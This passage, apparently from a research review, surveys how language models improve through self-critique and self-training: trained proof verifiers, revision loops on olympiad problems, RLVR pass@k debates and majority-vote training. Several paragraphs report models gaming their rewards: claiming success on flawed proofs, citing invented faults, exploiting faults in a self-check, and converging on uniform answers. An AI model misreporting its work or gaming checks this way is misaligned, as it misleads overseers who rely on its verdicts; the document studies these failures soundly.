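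Huang and Yang didn't measure how often their examiner was wrong, but their impression is that it seldom misses critical errors and sometimes flags gaps that any mathematician would accept.

### A critic trained on experts' marks

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained the critic directly for DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to claim success, even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws.

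To train the verifier, mathematicians marked a sample of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound but with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). If the experts gave a proof the mark $s$ and the verifier predicted $s'$, the verifier earned

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

A verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right mark while citing faults that didn't exist. The experts therefore marked some of the critiques too, and the researchers used those marks to train a meta-verifier that judges whether the reported faults are real. Adding its judgements to the reward raised the average quality of the critiques, as scored by the meta-verifier itself, from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted marks stayed equally accurate.

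The verifier then supplied the reward for training a model to write proofs. The proof's mark counted for 76% of it and the model's assessment of its own proof for 24%, so the model was rewarded for admitting faults it couldn't fix. As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to spot. The researchers ran many critiques of each new proof, used the meta-verifier to confirm the reported faults, and trained the verifier on the resulting labels. In the last two rounds of training, this automatic labelling replaced the experts entirely.

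The finished model wrote and checked the proofs by itself. It wrote 64 proofs for each problem and reviewed each proof 64 times, then revised the best ones until one passed all 64 reviews or it had done 16 rounds. Mathematical experts judged that it had solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems. They gave it 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90.

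This loop runs unaided, but training on the experts' marks had already shaped the model's weights. The result shows how far a loop can get with a good critic, but not whether a model could become a good critic without such marks. Huang and Yang used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 without modifying them, so those models may have learned to check proofs from similar training. Tayal and colleagues cite earlier work in which a separately trained critic improved a model's reasoning, and infer that the quality of feedback is the main bottleneck.

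### Revisions compared with more drafts

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that officially took part in IMO 2026. It uses three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra model, with no formal prover, tools or internet access. Official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one more than a gold medal required. The system isn't strictly unaided, because the three versions judge one another's proofs and one of them was also trained on proofs and critiques by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

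Revision contributed less at the contest than the system's design suggests. Three of the four proofs that earned full marks came from the first round of 384 drafts, and only the proof of problem 2 came from a revision. The official entry for problem 6 earned one point. The system kept working on that problem after the deadline, and independent mathematicians, grading without the official marking scheme, gave its eighth-round solution four points.

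The researchers also had each version write, judge and revise its own proofs of 30 other problems, which is close to an unaided loop. The standard released version had accepted proofs for five problems after the first round of 128 drafts per problem, and for 23 after eight rounds. A jury of three models from other companies gave the accepted proofs 34 points after the first round and 145 after the eighth, out of 210 for all 30 problems.

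Extra drafts seem to have helped much less than revisions. For the version trained with reinforcement learning, a second set of 128 drafts raised the number of accepted problems from 13 to 14 and the jury's score from 87 to 92. When the same version used its second 128 attempts for revisions, accepted problems rose from 7 to 12 and the score from 47 to 82. The comparison isn't exact, because the test of extra drafts used a looser acceptance rule, which had already passed more proofs at the start. If the top-ranked proof of every problem is counted, accepted or not, doubling the drafts raised the total score from 135 to 139. A search with one round of drafts and up to seven rounds of revision reached 180, though it made up to four times as many attempts as the doubled set.

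This is the clearest sign that revision can produce proofs that more sampling would rarely find. It also fits the observation that revision has few correct answers to spoil when most first attempts are wrong, unlike with GPT-3.5 on school arithmetic, where more of the first answers were right.

Moshkov and colleagues did measure their critics' errors, on 300 proofs that included many hard cases. They used the jury's marks as the standard and counted a proof as accepted only if every review gave it full marks:

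| Critic | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Released version, 8 reviews | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Version trained on another model's proofs and critiques, 8 reviews | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| That version and the reinforcement-learning version, 16 reviews | 1.1% | 81.3% |

The contest system used the strictest of these critics. A rejected proof stays in the pool, where the system can revise it or submit it if it finds nothing better, but accepting a wrong proof ends the search. So the system can still work if the critic rejects four out of five correct proofs, but not if it accepts many wrong ones.

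More reviews don't help if every critic misses the same error. The system accepted one proof even though a counterexample refuted its conclusion. All 16 of the system's reviews gave the proof full marks, as did eight more that the researchers later ran with the released version. At IMO 2026, both the system's own critics and the outside jury estimated its total at about 32 points, two more than the official graders gave, so the jury's scores for the other 30 problems may also be slightly high.

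### New mathematics in 2026

AI companies also reported proofs that no human had found. These proofs are harder to use as evidence because the companies disclosed much less about how their systems worked, and the systems often had help.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presents results on long-standing open problems and mentions an earlier disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns distances between points. According to Mint's *OpenAI's unreleased Astra AI solves 10 maths problems researchers couldn't crack*, the model produced the arguments, and researchers then used it to write them up before verifying the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The researchers seem to have used Lean to check finished arguments rather than to guide the search for them.

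OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, which would settle a question open for about 90 years. The search was clearly aided, since Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that around 10,000 agents worked on it at once, running code and consulting stored online material. Willison's post of the same title as OpenAI's paper (2026) quotes OpenAI's account that the agents found the proof in 88 hours and that another model took 17 more hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. So Lean doesn't appear to have supplied the argument here either.

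OpenAI began the search after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. A rumour that a problem is solvable is information. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related problems with an Anthropic employee and putting their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. By his account, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but didn't answer when he asked again whether the model had been trained on those drafts.

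Some later results look closer to an unaided loop. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* accompanied a large set of new results. On average, each took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) puts the number at 372 and reports OpenAI's statement that almost all came from one agent with one prompt. The announcement doesn't mention whether that agent could run code or look things up. About a third of the results came with formal proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI.

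None of this shows whether the models' training used formal checkers or trained verifiers. If it did, the models could have learned from them how to judge an argument, as DeepSeek's model did from experts' marks.

Like the program that scores AlphaZero's games, Lean is reliable and adds no facts about the world. If Lean checked every revision, the loop could come close to the first row of the table of misjudged steps, where the critic accepts no wrong steps. This is becoming more practical. Anthropic took 11 days in September to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and reported in November that it could do it in 30 hours.

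Lean checks only that the code proves the formal statement, so someone still has to check that the code matches the written argument. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that used Lean on the IMO 2026 problems and had a final judge make this second check. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs.

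### Recognising a step and recognising a proof

A valid proof follows from the problem and accepted mathematics, so a model that can carry out every step has the proof in the broadest sense, meaning that it can derive it. Huang and Yang describe their procedure as converting latent capabilities into proofs. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* takes a similar view of the 2025 results of Google's Deep Think system, because earlier models already seemed to have much of the raw material for such problems. This view is fair if eliciting knowledge includes deriving it.

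The claim that a loop can only favour answers the model already recognises is harder to defend. In the four-step example, almost certainly none of the drafts is a complete proof, but the model only has to recognise a correct step, keep it and try again. A loop can therefore build a correct proof that the model had almost no chance of writing in one attempt, and the tests on Nemotron suggest that this happens in practice.

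The model might well have recognised the finished proof if shown it, since the proof passes the model's own reviews. But each review checks the proof step by step, which is closer to working something out than to recognising it, as with multiplying out the possible factors of 8,051.

The loop still depends on the critic's judgement of each step. After all 16 reviews approved the proof, which a counterexample refutes, the system stopped searching for a better one.

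## Training a model on its own verdicts

Revising proofs in a loop leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model starts the next problem no better than it started the last. If the model is also trained on the answers that pass its own checks, its first attempt at a new problem might be as good as its final attempt used to be, and further critique might then produce better answers than it could reach before. The filtering rounds on school arithmetic stopped helping after two or three repetitions. Whether other kinds of training can do more depends on what reinforcement learning teaches a model, which researchers dispute even when the rewards come from an answer key.

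### One attempt or 256

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and a model's pass@k on a set of problems is the average of this quantity. Suppose a model solves seven of ten problems with probability 0.3 and the other three with probability 0.02. After training, it solves the seven with probability 0.9 and never solves the other three.

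| Attempts per problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 70.0% |
| 8 | 70.4% | 70.0% |
| 64 | 91.8% | 70.0% |
| 256 | 99.8% | 70.0% |

The trained model is the better choice for a single answer. But it no longer solves three problems that the starting model solved about once in 50 attempts, so the starting model solves more problems when each model gets eight or more attempts.

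*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model samples several answers to each training problem, a program checks them against an answer key or runs unit tests, and training makes the correct answers more likely. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but their base models overtook them with many attempts per problem on every benchmark. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

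After reinforcement learning, a model could solve almost no AIME problems that its base model couldn't. The base model also gave the trained model's responses probabilities about as high as those of its own more probable responses, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. In contrast, a model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, had a pass@k well above the base model's at every k tested. The stronger model's text can contain solutions that the base model would never write, whereas reinforcement learning uses only the model's own samples.

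RLVR has the advantage of correct rewards. A model that rewards itself learns from the same kind of samples, but its verdicts are sometimes wrong. If correct rewards can only make existing solutions more frequent, we would expect self-generated rewards to do no better.

### Whether falling pass@k means that nothing new was learned

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the pattern but question the conclusion. A typical run samples eight answers per problem. If one is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which puts pass@256 within about $10^{-15}$ of 100%. More training on that problem can barely improve pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied. In one run, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, while pass@256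 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The average also obscures opposite changes on individual problems. Chen and colleagues followed the problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems no longer were. A few of the new successes may be luck, since a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. Their other experiment, which updated the model only on problems where all eight samples were wrong, is more convincing. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. There were no right answers to reinforce, so the gain presumably came from making the wrong ones less likely.

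Another reply is that the training runs were too short. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes an early phase that concentrates on solutions the model already favours and a later one in which prolonged training leads to exploration and new abilities. Chen and colleagues' twenty passes show that repeating the same problems isn't enough. A likely reason, given in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), is that a model produces no correct solutions to learn from on problems just beyond its reach. The paper proposes leading the model up to them through a planned sequence of problems.

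Some critics object to pass@k because it counts a right answer even if the reasoning is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that base models often reach right answers this way, and proposes counting only answers whose reasoning another model approves. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the reasoning for the hardest problems that each model solved. On school arithmetic, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. They saw the same crossover on programming tasks, where guessing can hardly pass every unit test. So lucky guesses probably explain part of the base models' advantage on some benchmarks, but not all of it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding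 right answers does not guarantee sound reasoning after training either.

The best evidence for new abilities comes from tasks where the base model fails completely. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images navigated mazes. On mazes of five or more steps with at least two turns, the base model never succeeded, even with 512 attempts. Training extended the range it could handle from two steps to about six and raised its success rate on two-turn mazes to about 10%.

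### Combining skills

A model could also gain an ability by combining skills it already has. In *Composition-RL* (2026), researchers trained models on pairs of problems in which the second requires the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights scored 69.4%, up from 40.3% with ordinary training on single problems, and one with 30 billion scored 78.4%, up from 58.5%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle like the Game of 24 but with a variable target. Their models learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and to arrange the operations in ways not seen in training.

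Other experiments found much less. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both, and their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) may explain part of the disagreement. It tested models on chains of three to five algebra problems. Reinforcement learning helped substantially if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-problem chains, and did nothing if it had included only single problems. The paper notes that this conflicts with a 2025 study in which models learned to combine skills without such examples.

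As of 2026, most of these researchers seem to agree that standard RLVR mainly makes models more reliable on problems they can already solve. They still disagree about how often it enables models to solve problems they couldn't solve before, and whether that requires harder problems, a planned sequence of problems, or examples of combined skills. The positive results make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning can never go beyond the base model. But in every case, someone chose suitable problems and supplied accurate rewards, so the results show what a model might learn from its own verdicts if those verdicts were reliable.

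### Rewarding the majority answer

*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model without an answer key. The model answers each question many times, and every response that gives the most common answer earns a reward of 1. The procedure is unaided apart from the list of questions.

A wrong majority answer earns the same reward as a right one. If each update doubles the odds of the majority answer, its probability rises from 40% to 57%, then 73%, then 84%, whether or not it is correct. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that a model trained on one question ends up always giving its initial majority answer, provided that the majority never changes during training. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 problems one at a time, with its own confidence as the reward. Its temperature-zero answer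 changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only increased the model's confidence in its original answer.

That suggests a ceiling equal to the accuracy of the starting model's majority vote. But He and colleagues also report runs that went well above it. They trained two models by majority vote on the 30 problems of AIME 2024:

| Model | Best majority vote before training | Single attempt after training |
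|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 38.4% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

The larger model beat the vote by about five problems. Its majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on some of them, which the theorem's assumption rules out.

### How wrong votes can still teach

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by the fact that all the questions share one set of weights. Each question pushes the weights in some direction, and training applies the sum of the pushes from a whole batch. If there are $B$ pushes of typical size $s$ and the average cosine between two of them is $\rho$, the size of the sum is

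$$s\sqrt{B\,\big(1 + (B-1)\rho\big)}$$

Quadrupling the size of a large batch only doubles the sum of its pushes if they are unrelated ($\rho = 0$), but makes it almost four times as large if they share a direction. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the pushes from correct labels had an average cosine of up to 0.022. The errors introduced by wrong votes were 30 to 60 times less aligned, about as unrelated as the pushes from random rewards. In a large batch, the errors therefore mostly cancel and the useful signal remains. A question's own push accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, so a wrong label had little effect even on its own question.

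Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting correct labels. When they changed 30% of the labels at random, the expected update still pointed in the right direction. When they changed about 20% by a rule based on response length, the cosine between the expected update and the correct one fell to 0.29, and at about 30% it was slightly negative. The number of wrong labels therefore mattered much less than whether the errors followed a pattern.

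Training on some problems also corrected answers to others. The base model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in a MATH test set. After 20 updates on almost entirely different problems, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce. Only 4.4% of the initially correct majority answers became wrong. The model had become better at using what it knew, and the improvement carried over to those 13 problems, about which no critic had told it anything.

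This is a counterexample to the claim that self-training can only favour the answers a model already ranks first, though the effect is modest. On the full test set of 500 problems, training on majority votes raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with an answer key raised it to 84.5%. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 23.7 points with majority votes and 26.2 with the key. So most of the single-attempt gain from training on votes came from the model giving the same majority answers more reliably.

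### Better formatting or better mathematics

Some of the gain on single attempts may come from learning to write answers that scoring software can read, as in the first round of filtering on school arithmetic. He et al. cite earlier work that explains the first improvements in label-free training this way. Wilson et al. note that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, and they used a Qwen model in all their training runs.

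A majority vote is a better test than a single attempt because it can be right even if many responses are unreadable. Between the eighth and twentieth updates in Wilson and colleagues' run, the share of readable answers fell from 84% to 75%, while the accuracy of the majority answer stayed flat. The votes apparently didn't depend much on formatting, so formatting is unlikely to explain the 13 corrected problems. The same reasoning supports the AIME result, where the trained model's single attempts beat a vote over 1,024 samples. Repeating the experiment with other model families, starting from models that already use the right format, would be more conclusive.

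### When the model learns to agree with itself

A model that answered "7" to every question would earn a perfect majority-vote reward. When He et al. used majority-vote training on about 17,000 problems, it at first matched training with an answer key, but with longer training the reward for agreement kept rising while accuracy fell. They tried many settings, but even with the most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

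Rewards based on confidence fail in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of a response makes responses too short, as also happened when models selected their most probable answers. Rewarding low uncertainty per token encourages repetition, because a phrase the model has already written several times is easy to predict.

The number of training problems also matters. With 32 or 128 problems, majority-vote training stayed stable for 600 updates, but with 512 or more it collapsed. In one run with 32 problems, nearly all the majority answers were wrong and stayed wrong, yet the model still improved on other tests. He et al. suggest that training on a few problems changes the model only locally. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers a related explanation. A change that affects all answers alike, such as a preference for a certain value, is rewarded on every problem,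 so its advantage grows with the number of problems. In the paper's experiments, blocking this shared change prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

This is consistent with unrelated errors cancelling out. Majority voting works as long as the errors on different questions are unrelated, and the model starts to collapse once its errors point in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues measured the errors over nine updates and found that they were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would. They expect self-training to fail on widely shared misconceptions for the same reason.

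Wrong votes seem to cause the damage. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) used the correct answers to identify and exclude wrong majority labels, and training remained stable. With those labels included, the votes became less accurate, which produced more wrong labels for the next update. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this process can eliminate the right answer from a model's samples.

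An unaided model can't leave out the wrong labels, because it doesn't know which ones they are. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the errors in majority voting into two parts. One comes from taking too few samples, and more sampling reduces it. The other arises when the model's most probable answer is wrong, which they say is generally impossible to detect without outside supervision.

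### Written checks as the reward

Having a model check each answer can sometimes work better than counting votes, which is a crude form of judgement. He et al. trained two small base models on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, using each model's own verdicts as the reward. A prompt told the model to check that a solution used every number exactly once, and then to work out whether it reached the target. Both models became more accurate than they did when trained with a confidence reward. Around the 200th update, the models began to produce answers that exploited faults in the check, and the verdicts became less accurate. The verdicts' accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions continued to rise.

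He and colleagues call this an external reward, because the result of a sum doesn't depend on the model's confidence. But the model does the checking, so the only outside help is the supply of puzzles. The method also needs a model that can check answers competently. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two checking prompts, while a version that could already follow instructions learned with both and went from just over 60% correct to more than 80%. This result comes from one easily checked task and doesn't show that the method would work for proofs, where critics miss more errors.

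### Storing the consequences

Training can also store the conclusions a model reaches. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) proposes that a model should not give high probability to statements that contradict each other, and should give high probability to whatever follows from a statement it already considers highly probable. The model is given seed texts and writes statements that each one implies or contradicts, as material for training. The seeds can come from a trusted source, a user or the model itself, and the procedure is unaided only when they come from the model.

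A model that has to write down two composers' birth years to work out who was older could, after enough training on the conclusion, name the older one at once. The same approach could help with facts that models recall in only one direction, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The later SEAL (2025) gives a model more control over what it studies. The model writes its own questions and answers about a text and is rewarded according to how well it performs after training on them. SEAL helps the model study new material more effectively, but it is not an unaided loop because the text is outside information.

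Training a model on its own conclusions clearly adds to the answers it states and recognises. It also adds usable information, since a model that has stored 8,051 = 83 × 97 can give the factors without doing the division. But by the data-processing inequality, the new weights hold no more information about the world than the old weights and the training questions combined.

Stored conclusions can also make a model more reliable at long derivations that it could already complete some of the time. If a calculation takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it reaches the correct answer 35% of the time. If it can replace the first five steps with a stored result that is right 98% of the time, its success rate rises to 58%.

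Training a model on its own verdicts can also make errors permanent. One of the example seeds in *Deductive Closure Training* states that country music originated in the United Kingdom, from which a model might infer that the UK is famous for it. If the model wrote out this reasoning, a critic could find the false premise. Once the model has learned the conclusion without the premise, the next reviewer has only a confident statement about British country music to check.
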